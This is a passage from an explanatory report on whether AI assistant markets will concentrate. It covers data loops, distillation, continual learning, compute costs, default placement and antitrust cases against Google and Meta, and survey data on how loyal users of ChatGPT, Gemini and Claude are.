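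The economist Hagiu (2024) similarly argues in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* that data loops are naturally strong when ordinary use reveals what people want and the product can learn from it automatically, as with Spotify. He considers such cases rare. He also notes that a company can buy data more easily than it can acquire users. Cursor's data, for example, now belongs to xAI, which makes Grok.

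OpenAI could measure the loop as Klein and colleagues did, by training one copy of a model on all its users' conversations and another on a tenth of them. It doesn't appear to have published such a test, so the quality of rival companies' models is the best available evidence.

### Good models from companies with fewer users

In February 2026, Evans counted about half a dozen organizations with competitive leading models, overtaking each other every few weeks. If a larger user base produced a much better model, OpenAI's lead should have grown since 2022. Evans also knew of no way for one company to gain a lead that the others could never match.

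In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index of AI abilities compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of long office projects, Fable 5 came first, Kimi K3 came second, and OpenAI's model came behind both, although OpenAI had far more users than either Anthropic or Moonshot AI.

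This is fairly strong evidence against a powerful loop, but these tests measure difficult reasoning and professional work. A large user base might help more with guessing what a vague request means or choosing a tone people like. Anthropic also has many customers who write software, so it may not lack data for the work Claude does well.

Developers have moved toward open models as the gap has narrowed. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, the share of traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Total use of those models still grew nearly fortyfold, because the whole market grew so fast. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so these figures are weak evidence of how readily ordinary ChatGPT users would leave.

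### Distillation

A company can also benefit from a rival's users by training its own model on the rival's outputs, which is called distillation. If OpenAI used a million conversations to teach ChatGPT to explain tax forms clearly, another company could collect a few thousand of ChatGPT's explanations and train its own model to write similar ones. Hagiu and Wright similarly argue that, in software generally, an improvement anyone can see is easy to copy without the data behind it.

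In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this. According to Taboga, Anthropic alleged that they had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they concentrated on coding, using tools and working as an agent. Kimi K3 later did best in these areas, but Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training the model on such data.

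Sixteen million exchanges is only one for every 75 of ChatGPT's weekly users. If that was enough to reproduce much of a leading model's ability, conversations with users are a weak barrier to competition.

Taboga gives two reasons why copying may work less well than this suggests. First, a model trained by copying learns what the stronger model did, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at some point in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of 100-step tasks. A model trained by practicing tasks itself has learned from its own errors and can often get back on course.

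The second reason is that companies hide much of what rivals would most like to copy. A model may work through a problem in thousands of words before it replies, and the company can show users only a summary. Companies also slow down or block accounts that seem to be collecting outputs automatically. Taboga concludes that it isn't yet clear how long the advantage from private data will last. Distillation seems more threatening to an assistant that mainly answers questions than to an agent that carries out long tasks.

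### Continual learning

Evans named continual learning as the breakthrough most likely to create a network effect among AI models. A model with this ability would keep learning from its work after release, so what it learned from one user's task could help with the next user's. Today's models stay the same until their developers update them.

If an airline redesigns its refund page, one user's agent might spend 20 minutes finding the new form. With continual learning, every other user's agent could go straight to the form by that afternoon. An assistant with ten times as many users as a rival would usually find such changes first, and the rival couldn't copy the knowledge just by reading the assistant's replies.

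In Hagiu and Wright's theory, when a product improves while its customers are using it, its value to each of them depends on how many others join at the same time. People then have a reason to pick the assistant they expect others to pick, which brings back the problem of displacing an incumbent network.

Some of this knowledge would go out of date quickly, for example when airlines redesign their websites. The leader's advantage would then depend more on its current users than on its past ones. That would make continual learning more like an ordinary network effect, including the risk that the advantage collapses quickly if users start to leave.

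An assistant that learns from its users faces several obstacles. Training a model on something new can make it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, researchers at MIT built SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material and updates itself on it. As the updates accumulated, the model gradually lost some of what it had learned earlier. A model that learns from everybody could also reveal one user's private information to another, or learn from people who want to sabotage it. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day of its launch after Twitter users taught it to post racist messages.

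Evans argued in February 2026 that companies couldn't plan on a breakthrough. In October, Taboga still described a model as "a fixed and dated object" that contains no information about events after its training unless the surrounding system supplies it. Cursor's frequent retraining is a step toward continual learning, but it covers one narrow task with a very clear signal of success.

### The cost of computing

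The market could end up with only a few suppliers even if user data never gives any company an advantage. Suppose it costs $20 billion a year to keep a model competitive, however many people use it. That is $20 a year per user for an assistant with a billion users, and $400 for one with 50 million. The smaller company would have to charge much more or find investors willing to cover its losses.

Evans compares this with making computer chips, an industry without network effects. The cost of building a state-of-the-art chip factory doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's Law. The cost of each transistor kept falling, but fewer and fewer companies could afford the next factory. Dozens of companies once made the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC now has nearly all of that business. The number of companies making large airliners, which also lack network effects,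 shrank too, leaving Boeing and Airbus.

AI companies may be on a similar path. Evans reports that the four largest cloud computing companies spent about $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and planned at least $650 billion for 2026. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Korinek and Vipra identified computing, data and skilled staff as the main inputs that shape the industry's costs, and described competition among the leading companies as fierce.

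The history of Chinese models makes the outcome less certain. DeepSeek estimated that training the base model for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, cost about $5.6 million, plus $294,000 for a later stage. Outside estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra were $79 million and $192 million. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubted it. Demand for Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, exceeded the company's computing capacity within days, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. A company may be able to train a strong model cheaply but still need a lot of money to serve many users.

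Evans also thinks people might use many models of different sizes, some running free on their own devices. High costs would then protect only the companies that make the largest models.

Even if only three or four companies could afford to compete, the cost of computing would not tie a user to any one of them. TSMC has great power over the companies that need its chips, but people choose a phone without knowing who made the chip inside it.

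## Defaults, devices and control of access

Many people use whichever assistant their phone came with. New Android phones come with Gemini, and new iPhones come with Siri. OpenAI does not sell a phone, so most people reach ChatGPT through a device, browser or app store that belongs to a competitor.

### Why defaults hold people

Changing a phone's default search engine takes about a minute, which is worth 33 cents to someone who values an hour at $20. If effort were the only obstacle, a rival worth 3 cents a month more to that person would win them over within a year. People stay with defaults for much longer. Some never get round to choosing, and others assume that the default is the best product and never try another.

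Suppose a phone comes with assistant A. Half of its owners would prefer B if they compared the two, but only one owner in five does so in any given year. A still has 90% of the owners after one year and 66% after five, although it would have 50% if everyone had compared them.

Besides setting the default, a company that controls the device can give its own assistant the phone's side button and a spoken wake phrase, and let it read the screen and act inside other apps. Rivals may have less access. An ordinary iPhone app, for example, can't read the user's text messages. These limits lower q, a rival's quality advantage, because an assistant that is better in general may be worse on that phone. They matter most for agents, since an assistant that can't open the calendar or the messages can suggest a time for dinner but can't arrange it.

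### Microsoft and Netscape

Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and by January 1996 Navigator accounted for more than 80% of browser use. Microsoft's executives worried that developers would write programs for the browser, which worked on any computer, and that people would then need Windows less.

Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, and put it on new Windows computers. It forbade computer makers to remove the icon. It also gave AOL, a large internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop, and in return AOL made Internet Explorer its customers' browser. By November 1997 Netscape Navigator's share had fallen to 55% and Internet Explorer's had risen from about 5% to 36%, according to estimates that Microsoft itself used. AOL agreed to buy Netscape a year later, and by the early 2000s Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market. In 2001, after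 Netscape had lost the browser market, a US appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

Internet Explorer had also improved a great deal by its third and fourth versions, so Microsoft's control of Windows probably doesn't explain all of the browser's gains.

Evans notes that many people compare ChatGPT to Netscape, because Google and Meta now use their existing products to promote assistants that look much like ChatGPT. He thinks chatbots, like browsers, are hard to tell from one another, because each is essentially a box for input and a box for output. But he adds that Microsoft's victory over Netscape did not matter much, because the valuable products of the early web were websites such as Google and Amazon, which worked in any browser. If the same happens with AI, the company whose assistant comes with the phone might win a market that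 earns little, while others build the services people care about.

Internet Explorer's later decline shows that a default browser can lose its lead. Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006. Google launched Chrome in 2008 and advertised it on its search page. By Statcounter's estimate, Chrome overtook Internet Explorer worldwide in 2012, even though Windows computers still came with Internet Explorer and people had to download Chrome themselves.

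### Google's payments to be the default

Google did not own the iPhone, so it paid Apple to make Google the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's browser. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

Mehta found that Google handled about 90% of American searches, and about 95% on phones. In 2021 it paid phone makers, carriers and browser companies $26.3 billion for default placement. Apple received about $20 billion in 2022. Around half of American searches passed through the browsers and search boxes that these contracts covered. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default. In 2020 Google projected that losing Apple's default would cause a net loss of $28 billion to $33 billion a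 year.

Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine, but he objected that the contracts denied rivals the searches they needed in order to improve and left them little reason to invest. Such defaults therefore protect an incumbent's data feedback loop as well as its user base.

In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta refused the government's requests to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for defaults. He thought ending the payments would badly hurt companies such as Mozilla, whose Firefox browser depends on them. He also thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades.

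Several of the remedies apply to AI. In January 2025 Google began paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. The order bars exclusive deals for the Gemini app, as well as for search, Chrome and Google Assistant, Google's older voice assistant. Google also can't require manufacturers to install Gemini to get access to its Play Store. In December 2025 Mehta limited any deal for a default search engine or AI app to one year, so that rivals can bid regularly.

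The order also requires Google to give qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, some of its search index and some records of how people use its results. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results in 2024, and Google declined. These remedies let OpenAI compete for a place on Samsung's phones, but Google can still outbid it.

Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the verdict but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google replied in October that it had simply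 competed on quality, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9. The two sides were still arguing in Mehta's court about how to carry out his order.

### What happens when the default changes

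Browser companies and regulators have changed people's default search engines several times, with very different results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mozilla made Yahoo the default in American copies of Firefox in late 2014 | Yahoo's share of searches there rose from about 10% to nearly 30% in two months |
| Google had to offer Russian Android users a choice of search engine from 2017 | The share of Yandex, a Russian search engine, rose from under 40% to more than half by 2019 |
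| Google began showing a choice of search engines on new Android phones in Europe in 2020 | Google's share hardly changed |

Most Firefox users kept Google or went back to it. Yandex gained when Russians had a simple choice of search engine because they already knew and liked it. In most of Europe no rival was as popular, so people who had to choose usually chose Google.

A field experiment by Allcott and colleagues tested why people stay with a default search engine. When the researchers required American desktop users to choose one, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of switching did not explain why most people stayed with Google. When they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep it, and on average these users thought better of Bing than before. When the researchers changed the default to Bing, many people never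 changed it back. They estimated that Bing would gain 15 percentage points if people judged its quality accurately and gave the choice their attention.

These results suggest that defaults are strongest when people care little about the product or know little about the alternatives. ChatGPT is in a better position than Bing was because it is the most familiar assistant. If regulators required every new phone to prompt its owner to choose an assistant, ChatGPT would probably gain the most, as Yandex did in Russia.

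### Gemini on Google's own products

Google announced on August 11, 2026 that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million the previous October. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) points out that Google builds Gemini into Android, Chrome, Search and its Workspace office programs, so many of these people got it by default. Google was also replacing Google Assistant with Gemini and planned to shut Assistant down on Android in September. People who used Assistant for tasks such as setting timers could therefore become Gemini users without choosing to.

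Google's figures for iPhones give a rough idea of how much the default adds. The Gemini app has more than 100 million active users on Apple's mobile devices, where people have to download it. There are about three Android phones for every iPhone, so if Android owners had chosen to download Gemini at the same rate, it would have about 300 million Android users and 400 million users on all phones. Gemini's other 600 million users came from Google's placement of the app, from computers, or from Android owners liking Google's products more than iPhone owners do. The estimate can't separate these causes. iPhone owners also tend to be richer and may be more likely to try AI apps, in which case the default added even more.

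Google has not explained how it defines a monthly user, so Gemini's billion might include people who opened it once by accident. But the figure also leaves out some of Google's most effective placement. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, notes that it excludes people who use Gemini inside Gmail or Docs, and that AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, separately passed a billion monthly users. People who get a good answer from the search box have no need to open any assistant.

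### ChatGPT and Siri

Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024. Siri could offer to pass questions it couldn't answer to ChatGPT. OpenAI expected the arrangement to bring in billions of dollars a year in subscriptions, according to 張, and it considered legal action against Apple when that did not happen.

OpenAI described ChatGPT's integration with Siri in a court filing as "persistently underperforming". People had to take several steps to turn it on, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also argued that few people used Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that included the integration, according to TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*.

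OpenAI had a reason to play down the arrangement in that filing. Elon Musk's xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that their deal shut out Grok, and a little-used feature could hardly have done Grok much harm. Apple and OpenAI also denied that the deal was exclusive, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). But OpenAI had earlier considered suing Apple, which suggests that its disappointment was real.

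Siri's default status did little for ChatGPT because the side button still opened Siri, and most people had to find ChatGPT and switch it on as an extra. iPhone owners could also open the ChatGPT app about as easily as they could reach ChatGPT through Siri.

Apple then chose Google to supply the technology for a much more capable Siri. The result, Siri AI, relies heavily on Google's Gemini and was released with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). Google gains income and prestige, but Apple keeps the relationship with customers. They talk to Siri, Apple decides what Siri remembers, and Apple could later change suppliers without customers having to do anything.

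It is less clear whether Apple will let other assistants into Siri. In early June, Apple was reportedly planning a feature called Extensions that would let people use Claude, Gemini or another assistant instead of ChatGPT (MacRumors, *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT*, 2026). Apple left it out of its main announcements that month, which Pritchard considered an important omission (*WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, 2026). The new Siri app opens with Siri and lets the user switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, 2026). In September, a programmer found hidden code in iOS 27 that would let Claude work the same way (MacRumors, *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows*, 2026). Apple has therefore prepared for this, but it can still decide whether and when to allow it.

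Siri AI is also unfinished. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reports that Apple was still working on letting it do more inside Apple's own apps. OpenAI therefore has some months in which the iPhone's own assistant is limited.

### Rival assistants in WhatsApp

OpenAI made ChatGPT available through WhatsApp in December 2024, and more than 50 million people had used it there by October 2025. Some smaller assistants, such as Luzia and Poke, relied heavily on messaging apps to reach people. They used the same software that airlines and travel agents use to message their customers.

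On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms of that software to ban general-purpose assistants other than its own, Meta AI. The ban took effect in January 2026. Italy's competition authority had ordered Meta in December to suspend the ban in Italy, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. In March Meta readmitted its rivals for a fee, and in May it offered them a free month, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

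The Commission decided that the fee had the same effect as the ban. On June 9, 2026, it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its yearly revenue. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission rarely issues such an order before finishing an investigation, and had last done so in 2019.

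The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, feared that the market could otherwise tip before the Commission reached a decision, as other digital markets had. She also argued that Meta had given no convincing reason for its ban (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It had also argued that assistants strained its systems and didn't need WhatsApp to reach people. The Commission rejected these arguments in the full decision, which MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarizes.

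Meta's point about need is fairly strong for OpenAI, since ChatGPT lost access to WhatsApp in January and still added about 300 million weekly users between February and the autumn. It is weaker for a little-known startup, which can more easily persuade people to send it a message than to install an app.

The market would probably not tip as social networks did, because an assistant's users gain little from one another. But if Meta AI were the only assistant in WhatsApp for three years, its stored memories and users' habits could make many millions of people hard for a newcomer to win. The case for early action is therefore reasonable if memory does keep users from switching.

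### Websites that keep agents out

An agent also needs access to the websites where it works. On November 4, 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent could shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary person using Chrome. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer.

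In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon and temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. The judge reasoned that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold within days. The dispute bears directly on a question Catalini, Hui and Wu raised about whether the law treats an agent as the user or as automated traffic.

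eBay changed its terms in February 2026 to forbid agents that place orders without a human review, unless eBay has approved them. Both companies have sound reasons to be careful, including fraud and orders that customers never meant to place. Amazon, like Instacart, also stands to lose advertising income, which brings it more than $50 billion a year.

These blocks hurt all outside agents, so by themselves they don't favor ChatGPT over Claude. They would if a large website admitted only some agents. Amazon could, for example, let in one company's agent in return for a share of its income. OpenAI could afford such a deal, but a startup probably could not. An agent with exclusive access to Amazon would also be harder to replace than one that uses the same websites as every other agent.

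### OpenAI's browser

OpenAI has tried to reduce its dependence on other companies' products. During the search case, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome if the court made Google sell it. OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, for Macs on October 21, 2025. Users can open ChatGPT beside a page, and its agent can click and type on websites where they are signed in. In March 2026 OpenAI was planning to combine Atlas, ChatGPT and Codex in one desktop program.

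OpenAI's browser, Atlas, lets the company see what the user is doing and add features without Google's permission. But Atlas uses Chromium, the free software that Google maintains and uses for Chrome, so OpenAI still depends partly on Google.

Chrome's rise is an encouraging precedent for OpenAI. Google persuaded people to replace their default browser by advertising a better one on a page they already visited, and OpenAI has a similar page in ChatGPT. But OpenAI has less of an opening than Chrome had against Microsoft, because Google added Gemini to Chrome in 2025 and in January 2026 gave some American subscribers an agent that can carry out tasks in the browser. They don't have to install anything to use it.

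### Devices made for AI

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io Products, a hardware startup founded by Jony Ive, who had led the iPhone's design, for about $6.5 billion. In a court filing in February 2026, OpenAI said its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. News reports that month described a smart speaker with a camera, costing $200 to $300, but OpenAI has not confirmed the reports.

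Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, accusing it of using stolen secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (complaint quoted in Zimmermann (2026), *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). The suit also names io Products and two former Apple employees (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). OpenAI has since accused a former worker of taking confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, and has asked for time to consider counterclaims (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). No court has ruled on either accusation. A ruling for Apple could delay OpenAI's device, and ChatGPT will depend on Apple's App Store to reach iPhone owners whatever the outcome.

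Earlier AI devices sold badly. In April 2024, the startup Humane began shipping its AI Pin, a small computer worn on the chest, for $699 plus $24 a month. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and a phone could do most of the same things faster. Humane sold most of its assets to the computer maker HP for $116 million in February 2025, and the pins stopped working at the end of that month. The $199 Rabbit R1, a handheld device from another startup, sold about 100,000 units. Five months after its launch, its founder said that about 5,000 people used it on a given day.

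Neither device replaced its owner's phone, so each had to be useful enough to justify buying and carrying a second device. Meta's AI glasses have done better. Its partner EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, reported sales of more than seven million pairs in 2025. Many people already wear glasses, so these add little trouble, and their camera and speakers are useful without AI.

People would not have to carry a speaker that stays at home, but it would compete with cheap speakers from Amazon and Google. Most people would also still use ChatGPT on their phones. Even if OpenAI sold ten million devices in the first year, an excellent start, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have one.

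### European rules on opening phones

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to give other companies free access to the same phone hardware and software features that their own products use. In January 2026 the European Commission began to set out what this means for AI on Android, concentrating on the features that Gemini uses. It also began to specify how Google must share search data with rivals, including whether AI chatbot companies are entitled to it.

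Google appealed the resulting decisions in September, objecting that they would make it share people's search histories without enough anonymization and would weaken security on Android (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The security concern has some basis, because an assistant that can read the screen and act in other apps can also read a bank balance, and a malicious one could do a great deal of harm. But Google asks people to trust Gemini with the same access, so the main question is who should decide which other companies are trustworthy.

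The act doesn't fully cover AI assistants. It requires a choice screen, which asks people to pick a product when they first use a device, for browsers and search engines that the Commission has named. The Commission named no virtual assistants in its first round, so a European buying an Android phone is asked to choose a search engine but not an assistant. The act also requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other messaging services that ask for it, but doesn't oblige Meta to let AI assistants answer people inside WhatsApp. The Commission therefore had to use ordinary antitrust law against Meta's ban.

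Since a new smartphone law took full effect in Japan in December 2025, Apple has let iPhone owners there assign the side button to a voice assistant other than Siri.

### Whether defaults can move users

Placement alone has not worked well for AI assistants. Microsoft put Copilot on the Windows taskbar and, from 2024, gave it a dedicated key on new keyboards. Yet in Zou's survey, only 17% of users had Copilot or one of five other small rivals as their main assistant.

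Both quality and placement have contributed to Gemini's growth. Its share of visits to AI websites rose from 13.6% to 24.2% in the year to October 2026, and most people who type in Gemini's address have chosen to go there. According to 林, the gains had stalled by midyear, even though Google was still promoting Gemini in Android and Chrome. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users about ten weeks before Gemini did, without being the default on any major phone. Claude's share also grew quickly, though no phone came with it as the main assistant.

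Defaults therefore don't seem able to take users away from an assistant they have chosen and like. They work better on people who haven't chosen one and on casual users, of whom ChatGPT has many. Someone who opens ChatGPT twice a week to check a fact may gradually stop, without ever deciding to, if Google Search answers just as well. OpenAI might not notice until much later.

Control of devices could matter more as people hand tasks to agents, because the company that controls a phone's software can then limit what rival assistants can do, as well as how easily users notice them. Europe may provide a test. If the courts uphold the Commission's decision on Android, ChatGPT and Claude will be able to use features there that Google can still reserve for Gemini elsewhere. Researchers could then compare how many people switch assistants in Europe and in the United States. A small difference would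 suggest that access to the phone was not the main obstacle to switching.

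## How loyal users of AI assistants have been

An assistant that keeps 97% of its users each year still has 74% of them after ten years, while one that keeps 90% has only 35%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their yearly retention rates, so outsiders have to judge loyalty from user counts, market shares, surveys and a few episodes in which people had a reason to leave.

### ChatGPT's growth

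ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). 林 reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, it passed a billion in July, although The News in Data says August. By late September OpenAI gave a figure of 1.2 billion. Sacra has the same figure for early November, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* repeats it in December. Growth therefore seems to have slowed after September, but rounding to the nearest hundred million could hide tens of millions of new users.

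OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025, according to The Information (2026). It got there seven months late, but still far faster than Facebook, which opened in February 2004 and took eight years and seven months. Facebook's *One billion* (2012) dates the milestone to September 14, 2012, and Ortutay's *Facebook now home to 1 billion monthly users* (2012) reported it three weeks later. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives Facebook's time as six years, but that is closer to the time it took to reach 500 million, in July 2010.

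Someone with two ChatGPT accounts may count as two users, according to a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 usage study cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). OpenAI used a cookie, a small file in the browser, to recognize people who had not signed in. If one of them deleted it, they would look like one user who left and another who arrived. It's unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

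The totals are also a poor measure of how many users left. A rise from 900 million to 1.2 billion could mean that 300 million people joined and nobody left, or that 600 million joined and 300 million left.

Paying users are a somewhat firmer sign of commitment. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and nine million paying business users in February, about 59 million in all, and announced more than 100 million paying subscribers in December. That is an increase of about 70%. Some reports described it as a doubling, but the new total includes business plans and the 50 million did not (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The paying share of weekly users rose from roughly 6.6% to 8.3%, although some of the increase may come from cheaper plans.

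For OpenAI, how long subscribers stay matters as much as how many there are. If 3% of subscribers cancel each month, the average one stays for about 33 months and pays $667 at $20 a month. If 6% cancel, the average subscriber pays $333. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has told employees to prioritize a measure based on the present value of future revenue, which makes the number of active users less important.

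### What market shares measure

At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistant apps, Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by 林. Hale (2026) notes in *The end of the AI honeymoon?* that this was the first time ChatGPT's share had fallen below half. Similarweb's October figure for ChatGPT is higher, at 55.7%, because it measures visits to AI websites instead of share of the app market.

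Sensor Tower appears to calculate these shares from the sum of each assistant's monthly users. The News in Data gives Sensor Tower's May estimates as 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, which match the three shares if the total is about 2.4 billion. Someone who used all three assistants that month would count three times, so ChatGPT's share can fall even if nobody leaves. If 100 million ChatGPT users also started using Claude, ChatGPT's share would drop from about 46% to 44%.

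Similarweb counts visits, so a person who opens ChatGPT five times a day counts for much more than one who opens it once a week. It also leaves out phone apps, so it understates Gemini, which many people use on Android phones, and may overstate assistants that people mostly use at a desk.

A third measure counts the people who open an assistant's phone app on a given day. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT had 78.5% of daily users in December 2025, based on Sensor Tower's data on seven assistants. A daily count favors the assistant people open most often.

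| What each figure counts | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of phone apps, worldwide | December 2025 | 78.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Monthly users, worldwide | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Visits to websites, worldwide | October 2026 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Main assistant, American users | June 2026 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% |

Dates also matter, because Gemini and Claude grew quickly in early 2026. Similarweb estimates that Gemini's share of visits reached about 27.8% around May 2026 before slipping, and that Claude's rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in the year to October. ChatGPT has regained a little share since April.

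Market share is also a poor measure of loyalty while the market is still growing. In the period that Cohen and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79%, but the number of people who opened it each day rose from 122 million to 392 million.

### Trying an assistant and relying on it

Zou's survey of 1,999 Americans is the fullest account of how people divide their use among AI assistants. Zou works for Profound, an AI search company that may have an interest in showing that several assistants matter. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Zou weighted their answers to match the age, education and industry of American AI users.

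In the previous month, 86% of them had used ChatGPT, 77% Gemini, 35% Copilot and 34% Claude. The figures for all eight assistants add up to 292%, so each person had used about three on average.

At least 63% of the survey's respondents had used both of the leading assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini, in the past month. About 14.3% had not used ChatGPT and 22.6% had not used Gemini, which adds up to 36.9% if no one belonged to both groups.

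Most people still had a clear favorite. Zou defines a person's main assistant as the one that handles most of their tasks. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all respondents and for about two thirds of those who had used it that month. Gemini was the main assistant for one third of its users that month, and Claude for about one fifth of its users. So many respondents had used both ChatGPT and Gemini that ChatGPT's lead can't come mainly from people who have never seen Gemini.

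Four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on more than one. Someone who wrote software with Claude and used ChatGPT for everything else counted as relying on two, but someone who had asked Gemini for a recipe once and otherwise used only ChatGPT did not.

Among people whose main assistant was Claude, 51% relied on more than one assistant, compared with 38% of those whose main assistant was Gemini. Claude's users gave habit the least weight as a reason for their choice and gave the highest score, 4.0 out of 5, to how well the assistant suited them. Gemini's users gave the lowest rating to the difficulty of switching, 2.9 out of 5, yet they were the least likely to use several assistants, which suggests that many were content or indifferent.

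When people split their tasks among assistants, a rival can win one kind of work without winning the rest. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of people's coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%, though it was the overall favorite of only 7%. People who split their tasks this way still count as ChatGPT users, much as Facebook kept the members who spent more and more of their time on TikTok.

Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and privacy terms. On average they would pay $11.20 a month more for one in which no employee could read their conversations. That is more than the $8 or so a month that changing agents might cost a user. If people meant it, a rival with better privacy could win many of them over. But people often say they would pay for privacy and then don't. Zou also found that knowing an assistant's data policy was a better predictor of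 whether someone acted than worrying about privacy.

The sample probably leans toward committed users. Of its ChatGPT users, 32% had a paid plan, either their own or through an employer or school, compared with about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide. Some of the gap may be because Americans are richer than most of those users, but people who answer online surveys for money may also be unusually keen on new software.

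*Beyond Benchmarks* drew the bolder conclusion that switching costs are "negligible". Its researchers collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through technology groups on Reddit and professional networks. About 80% of those who described their habits used AI every day. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82% had used at least two in the past six months, and the average was 2.8.

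Those figures for how many assistants people try are almost the same as Zou's four in five and average of about three, but *Beyond Benchmarks* did not measure what a person would lose by leaving the assistant they use most.

Some people in the same survey did change their main assistant. It recorded 49 moves to Claude, Gemini, Grok or the French assistant Mistral, 40 of them from ChatGPT. Most people started with ChatGPT, so most moves would have been from it even if its users were just as loyal as other assistants' users. The sample is too small to say how common such moves are.

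### How often people come back

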